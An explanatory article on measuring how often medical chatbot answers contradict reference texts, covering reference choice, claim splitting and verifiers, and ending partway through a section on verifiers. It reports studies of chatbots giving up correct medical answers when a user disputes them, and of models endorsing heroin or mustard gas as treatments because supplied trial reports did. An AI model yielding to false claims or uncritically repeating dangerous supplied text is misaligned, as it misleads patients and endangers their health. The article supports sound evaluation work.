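# Measuring how often medical chatbot answers contradict reference sources, and what the rates mean for patient safety

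## What it means for a medical answer to contradict a reference

A medical chatbot is a conversational AI program that people consult about their health, whether a specialist product or a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. These chatbots run on large language models, which compose text from patterns in their training data and can produce wrong statements in the same tone as right ones. Evaluators often count the wrong statements by comparing each answer with a text that medical experts trust, such as a clinical guideline, and counting the statements that conflict with it. Dividing that count by a stated total gives a contradiction rate.

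In a fictional example, a patient asks a chatbot: "I'm on lisinopril for blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for headaches?" Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a common class of blood pressure drug. The reference is a guideline passage, also fictional: "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure in adults who take an ACE inhibitor. Paracetamol is the preferred painkiller for them. Patients who take ibuprofen with an ACE inhibitor and then pass much less urine than usual should see a doctor the same day." The chatbot replies that paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is the better painkiller for someone on lisinopril, that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure, and that paracetamol usually starts to ease a headache within an hour.

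| Matter | Chatbot's answer | Guideline passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of painkiller | Paracetamol is better | Paracetamol is preferred | Supported |
| Ibuprofen and blood pressure | No effect | Can raise it | Contradicted |
| Speed of paracetamol | Within an hour | Nothing | Unverifiable |
| Passing less urine | Nothing | See a doctor the same day | Omission |

The guideline passage is the reference text, the source against which an evaluator checks the answer. A drug label or a physician's own answer to the same question can also be the reference text. Each of the chatbot's three statements is a claim, meaning a statement small enough to judge true or false by itself. A single sentence can contain both a correct and an incorrect statement, so a verdict on the whole sentence would hide one of them.

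A claim is supported if the reference text implies it. Even the easy case in the table requires some outside knowledge, because the passage never mentions lisinopril and the reader has to know that it is an ACE inhibitor. A claim is contradicted only if it and the reference text cannot both be true, which is a strict test. For example, if the chatbot had written that a single ibuprofen tablet seldom changes blood pressure much, that would not contradict the passage, because a drug that "can" raise blood pressure need not do so every time. Instructions are neither true nor false, so advice contradicts the reference if a patient could not follow both. "Take ibuprofen rather than paracetamol" contradicts the passage in this way.

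The remaining verdict, unverifiable, covers claims that the reference text neither implies nor conflicts with. The claim about the speed of paracetamol is correct, but a reader could not learn that from the passage. Researchers in language processing call the three relations entailment, contradiction and neutral, and the task of telling them apart natural language inference. A verifier, such as a physician or another language model, assigns the verdicts.

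### Omissions and hallucinations

The fourth row of the table is different because it shows an omission, which is something the patient needed to be told but the answer leaves out. Here it is the warning about passing less urine. An evaluator who only checks each claim in the answer will miss it, because the answer makes no claim about it. To find it, the evaluator has to start from the reference text and look for what is missing from the answer.

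Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, built a test that works this way. They collected 1,212 questions that patients had put to physicians on K Health, an online clinical service, and had physicians write full answers to 201 of them. Other physicians then divided those answers into 1,589 separate statements, with a language model suggesting the divisions. They marked 892 statements as "Must Have", meaning crucial to tell the patient, and the other 697 as "Nice to Have". The test takes each statement in turn and asks whether the chatbot's answer implies it, contradicts it or does neither. Manes and colleagues call the first of their two measures comprehensiveness:

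comprehensiveness = Must Have statements that the answer implies ÷ all Must Have statements

If physicians marked all three sentences of the fictional guideline as Must Have, the chatbot's answer would score one third, because it implies the sentence on paracetamol but contradicts the one on blood pressure and omits the last. The best model that Manes and colleagues tested covered 67.7% of the Must Have statements. Those models are now old, so the figure is historical, but it shows how much an answer can leave out without stating anything false.

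Their second measure is a "hallucination rate". In the broad sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or has no source. In the fictional answer, only the claim about ibuprofen and blood pressure is false, so an evaluator who counts false statements finds one hallucination. An evaluator who counts statements the reference text doesn't support finds two, because the text doesn't support the correct claim about the speed of paracetamol either. Manes and colleagues use the word more narrowly, counting the physicians' statements that the chatbot's answer contradicts. That count is also one here, but in other answers it can differ from the number of false statements.

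Suppose the chatbot had added that an adult may take as much paracetamol as the pain requires. This is false and dangerous, because an overdose can destroy the liver. But the guideline passage doesn't mention doses, so the claim doesn't contradict it and the count stays at one. The measure used by Manes and colleagues catches inaccuracies only on matters that the physicians wrote about. A model can therefore do well on it while making medically inaccurate statements, although they write that it can't. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates should first find out what each study counted.

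### Consistency with a reference and medical accuracy

The paracetamol overdose illustrates one of two ways in which factual consistency can differ from factual accuracy. An answer is factually consistent if it does not contradict the chosen reference text, and factually accurate if it agrees with the medical facts, which the text may misstate or omit. An answer that recommends unlimited paracetamol can be consistent with a passage that does not mention doses. A count of contradictions would not include this answer, and only an evaluator who also checks the unverifiable claims has a chance of catching the error.

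A correct answer can contradict a reference that is out of date. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy not to give them peanuts until age three. Since 2017, US guidelines have recommended roughly the reverse for these infants, with peanut foods introduced as early as four to six months, because trial evidence showed that early feeding prevents most peanut allergy. An evaluator who used the 2000 advice as the reference would wrongly mark the current advice as an error, and would give a better score to a chatbot that repeated the old advice.

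A chatbot answer that contradicts a physician's text is not necessarily wrong either. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an evaluation in which physicians wrote responses to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these responses with those of several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians', and accuracy was among the qualities it judged. The panel's preference does not show which individual statements were right, but it does mean that when a recent model and a physician's text disagree, an evaluator cannot assume the model is wrong without someone checking the disputed claim.

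A patient's own medical record can also be an unreliable reference. ChatGPT users in the United States can now connect their records so that answers draw on them. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. An answer that treats the drug as current would agree with the record but be wrong about the patient.

Comparing chatbot answers with a reference still has value. Medical facts can be checked only against a document or an expert, so every practical measure of accuracy measures consistency with some source. The quality of that source limits how well a contradiction rate can approximate an error rate.

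### Who measures, and for which decisions

Developers use measurements to decide what to fix and what to release. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. In *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work, explained that the physicians closest to the research team turn the wider group's judgements into evaluations and training data. Before OpenAI launched a version for health professionals, physicians also tested it for faults in nine rounds over six months.

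Most of this work does not yield a contradiction rate. OpenAI's main public test, HealthBench, scores answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria physicians wrote for each conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, but also communication, completeness and whether the answer sends the patient to a doctor when it should. A model can therefore raise its score by asking better questions, even if it makes as many false statements as before. The broad criteria are useful because a count of contradictions would leave out one of the failures OpenAI tracks, which is missing a red flag (a symptom that calls for urgent care).

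A figure from live use is closer to a contradiction rate. Automated monitors check ChatGPT's health responses for possible factual problems, and OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That is a large improvement, but a relative figure doesn't show how common the problems were before or after. A drop from 10% to 2.9% and a drop from 1% to 0.29% are both falls of 71%, and a patient would want to know which one happened. The result also depends on which problems the monitors can detect.

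Academic groups usually want to compare models or find out which techniques make them more reliable, and they tend to publish their materials so that others can repeat the test. K-QA is partly academic, as K Health produced it with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Manes and colleagues found that letting a model look up medical sources before answering reduced contradictions, while showing it sample answers made its own answers more complete. A developer choosing between these techniques would need to measure both contradictions and completeness. K Health also had a stake in the outcome, since the look-up systems in the comparison were the researchers' own. Publishing the questions and scoring code partly addresses this by letting outsiders run the same comparison.

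In all of these projects, clinicians write reference texts and serve as verifiers. They also have to decide whether to recommend a chatbot to patients or rely on one at work. An average over thousands of assorted questions may not help them much with that decision. A kidney clinic would care about answers like the one on ibuprofen, checked against the guideline the clinic itself follows.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

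OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week turn to ChatGPT with health questions. In January it had put the number at over 230 million, based on an analysis of conversations with identifying details removed. Both figures are the company's own counts and cover only ChatGPT. They may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI's research acknowledges duplicates from people with several accounts or devices.

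Independent surveys avoid that problem, though they cover only the United States. KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026). In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults about eight health and medical reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% used one for at least one of them (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). The two results are roughly consistent, since Pew's question also counts people who ask only occasionally. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* examined 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. About one in ten was mainly about health, more than for any other subject.

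At this scale, even a low rate produces many errors. If one answer in a thousand contradicted sound medical guidance, a billion answers would contain a million errors. In the KFF poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Confidence was higher, at 69%, among those who used AI for health at least monthly, but the poll did not test whether anyone could spot an error.

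### The steps of a measurement

An evaluator measuring a contradiction rate makes a choice at each of six steps, and each choice affects the rate.

1. Questions: collect the patient questions and record the chatbot's answers.
2. Reference: choose the text against which to check each answer.
3. Claims: split each answer into statements that a verifier can judge one at a time.
4. Verdicts: mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
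5. Check of the verifier: compare a sample of the verdicts with the judgement of qualified people.
6. Rate: divide the contradictions by a stated total. For the fictional answer on ibuprofen that gives one claim in three, or one answer out of one.

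## Choosing the questions and the reference text

An evaluator has to choose the questions and the reference text together, because an answer can't contradict a text that doesn't address the question. The two choices also determine what the rate measures. Checking a chatbot's answers to 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain against guidelines gives a contradiction rate for that topic and those guidelines. The rate for vaccines or pregnancy could be quite different.

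### Kinds of reference text

Evaluators commonly use four kinds of reference, and some combine them.

| Reference | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single guideline | Advice that conflicts with a named standard of care | Errors on topics the guideline leaves out, or that have changed since | Finding the passage that applies to each claim |
| A physician-written answer | Conflicts with what a physician would tell this patient, and omissions from it | Errors on matters the physician left out, and the physician's own mistakes | Physician time for every question |
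| A checklist of required elements | Omissions, including missing warnings | False statements that match no item on the list | Writing the list and scoring every answer against every item |
| Live web search | Errors on almost any topic, including recent changes | Errors that the retrieved pages share | Judging which pages to trust |

Guidelines already exist, and software can process them in bulk. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines to build an automated test. They argue that experts could not feasibly review every new model against every recommendation, so a language model does the scoring. They still needed 56 clinicians to confirm that the extracted recommendations, the test conversations and the scores were sound.

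A physician-written answer, as in K-QA, fits the question more closely than a guideline passage does, because the physician wrote it for that question. However, the evaluator needs physicians to write the answers and to revise them whenever medical knowledge changes, whereas a guideline's publisher handles the updates.

Checklists are better at finding omissions, but they take a lot of labour. In July 2026, for *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026), Gu, Gong and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao 60 questions about painful diabetic nerve damage. They listed six elements that a good answer to each question should contain, and five reviewers scored all 300 answers, producing 9,000 element scores. OpenAI's HealthBench is larger, with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to Fierce Healthcare's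 *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

A checklist score may not yield a contradiction rate. Gu and colleagues gave an element 2 points if the answer covered it fully, 1 if the coverage was incomplete or vague, and 0 if the answer omitted it, contradicted it or put unsupported advice in its place. An answer that omits daily foot checks and one that calls them unnecessary would both get 0, so the score wouldn't show which one contradicted the reference. The reviewers rated safety separately, which let them catch dangerous advice whether or not it matched an element. One chatbot, for instance, suggested warm-water soaking for a foot that had lost sensation, where a patient can't feel a burn.

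Live web search can find a source for almost any claim, including one about a drug approved last week, but the evaluator does not control the reference text. Two people who run the same search a month apart may check the same answer against different pages, so the evaluator should save the pages along with the verdicts.

### Outdated and incomplete references

A study of chatbots for patients with rheumatic diseases, such as rheumatoid arthritis, had both problems. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, built ten chatbots on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each chatbot used the latest valid German guideline for one disease as its knowledge base. For every question, software retrieved up to eight guideline passages and gave them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.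 Rheumatologists at 13 centres and several patient organisations shared links to the chatbots. The chatbots answered 6,291 questions between September 2025 and January 2026.

A second language model rated all 6,291 question–answer pairs. It classified 45.0% of the answers as fully guideline-adherent, 44.2% as partly adherent and 10.9% as not adherent. The rating depended on whether the retrieved passages supported the answer, so the 10.9% is not a contradiction rate. An answer could fail if it contradicted the passages or could not be verified from them, and a correct answer could fail if the software had retrieved the wrong passages.

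The ratings are also doubtful. Wilhelmi and colleagues compared them with one rheumatologist's ratings using Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The result was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53), which they classed as weak. The true share of non-adherent answers could therefore be well above or below 10.9%.

The same model did much better at rating whether answers were medically correct, whatever their source. Its AC2 on this task was 0.82 with one rheumatologist and 0.74 with another. It rated 79.1% of answers fully correct, 14.9% partly correct and 6.0% incorrect. Far more answers were fully correct than fully adherent, which suggests that many were right without support from the retrieved text. Wilhelmi and colleagues found appropriate answers that drew on the chatbot's general training, although they had instructed it to keep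 to the guideline. The rating model flagged 11 answers as potentially unsafe, and both rheumatologists agreed with it about one of them. Patients seemed satisfied, and gave a "like" to 92.9% of the 2,671 answers they rated.

At least one answer was wrong because it followed the guideline. It stated that no JAK inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Regulators had since approved drugs of this class, and one user's feedback named two of them, Rinvoq and Xeljanz. As with the old peanut advice, an evaluator who relied on the guideline would have accepted the wrong answer and rejected a correct one. The chatbot already had the latest edition, so using that edition as the reference would not have helped. For questions about drug approvals, an evaluator needs a current drug label or the regulator's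 list.

An old reference is especially misleading when the model is outdated in the same way, because the comparison then finds no contradiction. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) assembled 512 questions on which the medical consensus had changed and found that all eight models tested relied on outdated knowledge.

Newer models do better when given the new guidance, but they still don't always apply it in full. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and fully incorporated it into its recommendation in 77.9%. Answers that apply a revision incompletely can be clinically incorrect. Two clinicians reviewed 144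 such answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and judged 61 of them clinically incorrect. An evaluator can check for incomplete updating by including questions on recent revisions and recording the date and edition of every reference.

Incomplete coverage is harder to notice because it produces no visible error. The rheumatology chatbots declined to answer 263 questions. A rheumatologist reviewed these and found that the guideline contained answers to only 45. The other 218 all came from real users. When a chatbot does answer such questions, most of its claims can't be checked against the guideline. If the evaluator drops those claims, the rate describes only the topics that the guideline covers, so a report should state how many of the questions the reference covers.

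### When sources disagree

Even current and complete sources can conflict. Parker (2026), in *WashU Expert*, reports that in 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics began to maintain its own childhood vaccine schedule, which differs from the US federal recommendations. An executive order of 10 August widened the dispute by calling for fewer vaccines to be routine for all children and for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. Major medical organisations replied that scientific evidence does not support the changes. An answer that follows the Academy's schedule may contradict the federal one. Evaluators have to name the schedule they used and explain why they chose it, and official status is a weak reason when the dispute is about evidence.

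Some conflicts between guidelines are less public. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) attributes them mainly to separate organisations writing guidelines for separate diseases. A guideline on joint pain may recommend an anti-inflammatory drug that a guideline on heart failure advises against. If a patient has both conditions, a verifier who has only the joint pain guideline would mark advice to take the drug as supported, even though it is unsafe for that patient.

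Web pages disagree even more often. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) started from 130 health questions for which experts had already judged web pages and recorded the answer that scientific evidence supports. For 110 of these questions, the collection had pages on both sides. From these they built 920 pairs of contradictory pages covering 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. They asked eight models each question with no page, the correct page, the incorrect page, and both pages in either order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

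| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

An incorrect page made every model in the table less accurate than it was with no page. GPT-4o also lost 13.4 points when the incorrect page came before the correct one. These models are old, and current ones may do better. The experiment also tested models that answer questions, while a verifier judges somebody else's answer, but a verifier that searches the web has to read conflicting pages in much the same way. It would be sensible to run the verifier with the pages in both orders and have a physician review any claim whose verdict changes.

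### When agreement with the text is unsafe

A chatbot can also give dangerous advice by following the text it is supplied with. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* with 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each accompanied by reports of the relevant clinical trials. They replaced the real treatment in both the questions and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas or heroin. They then put the resulting 809 altered items to nine models.

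The models mostly answered as if the substituted treatment were real. When they were given the altered trial reports, up to 80% of their outputs about toxic substances showed no sign that they had noticed a problem. They chose "uncertain" more often without the reports, so the false evidence had made them less cautious. When Mo and colleagues told the models to be sceptical, every model still chose "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the substituted treatments than for the original ones.

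One can fairly object that most of the prompts asked what the supplied studies showed, so a model that reported their result arguably did as it was told. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually keep to the text they are given, but offer no rule for when to depart from it. Still, a doctor who read a trial of heroin as a routine treatment would point out the problem. The nine models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash but none of today's strongest, so the 80% is not a current estimate.

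Whatever the model, an answer that endorses heroin because the trial report does so does not contradict that report, and would score perfectly for consistency with it. A similar failure could happen if a patient pastes in a page from a website that sells a false cure. An evaluator should therefore check answers against a reference that is independent of the text supplied to the chatbot. The adherence rating in the rheumatology study used the same guideline passages that the chatbot had received, so it could not have caught the error about JAK inhibitors.

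### Where the questions come from

Real patient questions are the best basis for estimating everyday error. They include details that a test writer might not think of. For example, one rheumatology patient had taken a medicine for a week and a half, felt better but not well, and wanted to know when it would start working. A random sample of real questions also covers each topic about as often as patients ask about it. The estimate applies only to the people who supplied the questions. Wilhelmi and colleagues studied volunteers in Germany who had a rheumatic disease or suspected one, so their results are weak evidence about answers to parents asking about a child's fever. Real questions are also harder to work with because they can contain personal information and don't come with reference answers.

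Questions generated from the reference avoid that last difficulty. Tan and colleagues had a language model write one conversation for each of their 32,155 recommendations, then tested whether eight models would apply the recommendation. The models did so in 21.8% to 63.2% of conversations, with GPT-5 the highest. This kind of test works well for finding which recommendations a model tends to miss. But it counts each recommendation once, whether it concerns millions of patients or a few hundred, so the remaining 36.8% for GPT-5 is not an estimate of how often its everyday answers are wrong.

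The format of the questions matters too. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) used 90 multiple-choice questions from a government information website and found that four chatbots answered between 86% (ChatGPT) and 98% (Gemini) correctly. Patients don't supply a list of possible answers when they ask about a vaccine. Gu and colleagues wrote their questions in a patient's voice, but they drew them from guidelines, research and patient-education material, and cut 118 candidates to 60. They dropped some requests for individual doses and some emergencies because they could not turn them into standard questions, though a patient may well ask a chatbot about both.

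Some developers deliberately choose questions that models get wrong. OpenAI selected the HealthBench conversations for difficulty, and most models in 2025 still failed the 1,000 especially difficult cases in its HealthBench Hard subset, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. For *HealthBench Professional*, a newer test built on clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) selected examples so that those difficult for recent OpenAI models were roughly 3.5 times as common as in the pool of 15,079 candidates.

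Oversampling difficult questions is useful for developers, since a test that every model passes can't show improvement. But it inflates the error rate. Suppose a chatbot gets half of the difficult questions wrong and 2% of the others. If 10% of the questions in the original pool are difficult, its error rate on the whole pool is 6.8%. On a test where 35% are difficult, the same chatbot's error rate is 18.8%. An evaluator who knows the original proportions can correct for this by weighting the two groups to match them. The corrected rate would still describe only that pool, and clinicians' questions differ from patients' questions, so a rate measured on one group's questions may not hold for the other's.

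### What one-turn questions miss

Conversations in the rheumatology study averaged 4.1 exchanges, but Gu and colleagues, like many evaluators, opened a new conversation for every question and kept only the first reply. This kind of test can't show whether a chatbot would stick to a correct answer if the patient disputed it.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied what they call medical sycophancy, in which a model abandons the correct medical answer in favour of a user's false claim. For each of 500 consumer health questions, a language model wrote a plausible false claim, which a physician verified. The researchers then ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In half of the trials, the false claim came with the question. In the other half, the model answered first and a simulated user then disputed the answer.

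For the disputed answers, Ping and colleagues counted only trials in which the first answer was correct. The models switched to the false claim in 6.99% of these trials, compared with 2.53% when the claim came with the question. A one-turn test would have recorded all of those first answers as correct. The models switched more often when the user claimed to be a physician (9.01%) than a layperson (5.05%). Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the rate only from 7.80% to 6.30%, so a chatbot can still abandon a correct answer even when it has the right reference text.

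The rate varied widely around the average. Among disputed answers, it ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. Across all trials, it was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the other categories. After allowing for the conditions of each trial, Ping and colleagues found more variation between questions than between models. Two evaluators using different question sets could therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

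It is less certain that disputes after an answer are a greater danger than false claims in the question. SycEval, an earlier study that used questions from the same collection, found more sycophancy when the false claim came with the question. It tested proprietary models, whereas Ping and colleagues did not test ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an evaluator of those products would do well to try both arrangements. The 6.99% figure is also not an everyday error rate, because the simulated user disputed every answer. To estimate an everyday rate, the evaluator would also need to know how often real patients dispute a correct answer, which a sample of full conversations could show.

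## Splitting answers into claims and comparing them with the reference

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) explain in *DAHL*, a test of biomedical answers, that one error can make a partly correct sentence look wholly inaccurate. Judging whole sentences can therefore make a chatbot seem worse than it is. Splitting answers into claims before judging them avoids this.

Most automated versions of this procedure derive from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model breaks a text into "atomic facts", a verifier checks each one against a trusted source, and the score is the share of facts that the source supports. Min and colleagues developed it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. Biographies suit the method because a sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" needs little context. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows that medical answers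 are harder to split because they contain many conditions, hypothetical cases and instructions.

### From an answer to a verdict

The comparison takes four steps.

1. Split the answer into claims, and set aside sentences that no medical source could confirm, such as "That sounds painful."
2. Word each claim so that it makes sense alone, with its dose, the people it applies to and any exception.
3. Find the passage in the reference text that deals with the same matter.
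4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

A claim can get the wrong verdict if splitting removes its conditions. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day, unless they have liver disease." The reference is a fictional guideline passage: "Adults with liver disease should take no more than 2 grams of paracetamol a day." The table shows what happens if the splitter keeps the exception and if it cuts the sentence at the comma.

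| Splitting | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exception kept | Adults without liver disease can take up to 4 grams a day | Unverifiable |
| Exception kept | Adults with liver disease should not take as much as 4 grams a day | Supported |
| Exception lost | Adults can take up to 4 grams a day | Contradicted |
| Exception lost | They have liver disease | Unverifiable |

Without its exception, the claim about 4 grams covers all adults, including those with liver disease, so it conflicts with the guideline. The chatbot's original sentence excluded those patients and did not contradict the guideline, but the bad split created a contradiction in one of the two resulting claims.

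Bad splitting can also hide an error. Manes and colleagues warned their physicians about this when they built K-QA. One answer recommended that patients with diabetes and high blood pressure take either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, a related type of drug, but not both. If an evaluator splits this into two statements, one recommending each drug, a chatbot answer that tells the patient to take both will match both statements and score well despite being wrong. The physicians therefore kept "either, but not both" in a single statement. They also kept "if" clauses whole, so that "medication may be necessary if lifestyle changes are not enough" did not become "medication is needed".

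Negations and causes need the same care. Under the splitting instructions in *TriQua* (2026), the model must keep "not" in the main statement, since a verifier could overlook it in a separate qualifier. A verifier can also miss a false causal link if the answer is split at "because". If a chatbot writes "Your headache went away because you took an antibiotic", both halves may be true even though the antibiotic did nothing for the headache, so the verifier can catch the mistake only if the claim includes "because".

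### A splitter designed for medical answers

Huang and colleagues tested how much a splitter adapted to medicine would help. They took 300 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to patients, and had a language model expand each doctor's reply to make it more like a chatbot answer. The model added explanations and sympathetic remarks but was told not to change the doctor's recommendations.

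One sentence said that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, "they" might recommend a specialist more familiar with the tests. The FActScore method split it into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The first two claims state as fact what was only a possibility in the original sentence. The third omits the condition, and a verifier can't tell who "they" are.

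Huang and colleagues gave their own splitter, also called MedScore, instructions to avoid each of these faults, eight corrected examples, and the text around each sentence. They compared it with FActScore and with VeriScore, a later method that extracts only claims it treats as verifiable. The last two columns come from three answers they checked by hand.

| Splitter | Average claims per answer | Claims in the three answers | Valid claims among them |
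|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 75 | 14 (18.7%) |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 39 | 28 (71.8%) |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 10 | 9 (90.0%) |

Huang and colleagues report that their method extracts "up to three times more valid facts" than existing ones. It extracted 28 valid claims, compared with VeriScore's 9, and twice as many as FActScore. These counts come from three answers, which are too few to establish either ratio. The averages cover all 300 answers, so they are better evidence that the methods behave differently, but they don't show which claims are valid.

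In the hand-checked answers, 17 of the 75 claims FActScore extracted had lost a condition or some other part of their meaning, the same fault that produced the false contradiction about paracetamol. VeriScore made few mistakes but left out a lot. It extracted no claims from 14.67% of the 300 answers, so a verifier could not have found any errors in those answers.

Huang and colleagues then checked the claims against several sources, including the doctor's original reply, a collection of medical literature and the verifier's own knowledge. The scores varied significantly with the splitter, the source and the language model. Two factuality scores for the same chatbot may differ only because the evaluators used different tools, so evaluators should name each tool when they publish a score. Readers also can't convert these scores into contradiction rates, because the verifier could answer only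 "true" or "false", and "false" included claims that the source didn't cover.

### How much to put in one claim

FActScore is designed to split answers into the smallest possible claims. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedSNIP* that such claims are often too small for medicine. If an answer gives a patient's potassium level, the normal range and the conclusion that the level is high, the verifier needs all three together to judge the conclusion. They took 276 answers that physicians had already checked as 5,755 small claims and regrouped the claims into 2,524 larger units called snippets.

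Their annotators merged claims when the items in a list made sense only as a set, when a cause or condition belonged with its consequence, or when a conclusion depended on the findings just before it. They kept self-contained facts separate and started a new claim when the topic changed. They also separated distinct facts about the same subject, partly because a verifier might miss one false claim among several true ones.

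Iqbal and colleagues tested snippets on three datasets and found that verifiers detected false statements at least as well with snippets as with small claims. Among the merged types, detection improved most for chains of causes and conditions. Snippets helped mainly with long answers and capable verifiers. They also cut the number of calls to the verifier by 24% to 73%, although an expensive splitter can cancel out the savings.

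Lists are difficult to split into claims. For a traveller to Brazil, the K-QA physicians wrote separate statements recommending the typhoid and yellow fever vaccines, because each matters by itself. A merged statement would not show which vaccine a chatbot had left out. It seems best to split a list whenever one missing or incorrect item could affect the patient's care, and to merge claims that a verifier can't judge separately. The choice also changes the rate, because merging leaves fewer claims in the denominator.

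Some claims are correct in general but wrong for the person who asked. Annotators judged every snippet both in general and for that person, and the two verdicts differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. To detect these cases, a verifier needs the patient's question as well as the claim. Iqbal and colleagues also tried giving the verifier the chatbot's full answer to clarify words such as "it" or "this drug", while instructing it not to treat that answer as evidence. Without such an instruction, a verifier might accept a claim because the chatbot had repeated it elsewhere in the answer.

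An evaluator should check the splitter by reading its output. Seo and colleagues compared the number of claims that GPT-4o and a human annotator extracted from 99 responses and found no significant difference. Similar counts are weak evidence that a splitter works, because two splitters can extract the same number of claims and still lose different conditions. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a method for veterinary answers, reviewed 120 randomly chosen segments alongside their extracted claims and found problems in 11, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting the faulty splits changed those segments' scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. Errors from a good splitter may therefore have little effect on an overall score, but the evaluator has to check this for each new kind of answer.

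An automated method can split text more like people do and still be less useful for finding errors. In the MedSNIP study, one method extracted small claims and then grouped them into snippets, while another wrote snippets directly from the sentences. The grouping method matched the human snippets more closely, but verifiers caught false statements better with the direct method.

### Finding the relevant passage

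If the reference is a short physician-written answer, the verifier can read all of it for every claim. If it is a large collection, software has to pick out the relevant passages. Huang and colleagues retrieved the five closest matches for each claim from medical textbooks, research abstracts and a clinical reference work. They had also included Wikipedia but dropped it after the search returned plot points from medical television programmes and films.

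Iqbal and colleagues built a verifier that writes a search query, retrieves up to three passages from the web and up to three from the research database PubMed, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. If the confidence is too low, it searches again, for up to five rounds. If it still can't decide, it is instructed to favour abstaining over giving an unsupported verdict.

A failed search can hide a contradiction. If the software retrieves a passage about how quickly paracetamol works, it will label a false claim about the maximum dose unverifiable, even when the correct dose is elsewhere in the same guideline. The evaluator should therefore check a sample of the unverifiable claims against the reference by hand, to separate claims the reference doesn't cover from retrieval failures.

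### Three kinds of verifier

The cheapest verifier is an NLI classifier, a small language model trained on labeled pairs of texts. It reads the passage and the claim and gives a probability for each of three labels, entailment, contradiction and neutral. It can process thousands of pairs quickly and run locally, which helps if the questions contain patient information. However, it has limited medical knowledge, and what it counts as a contradiction depends on how its training examples were labeled.

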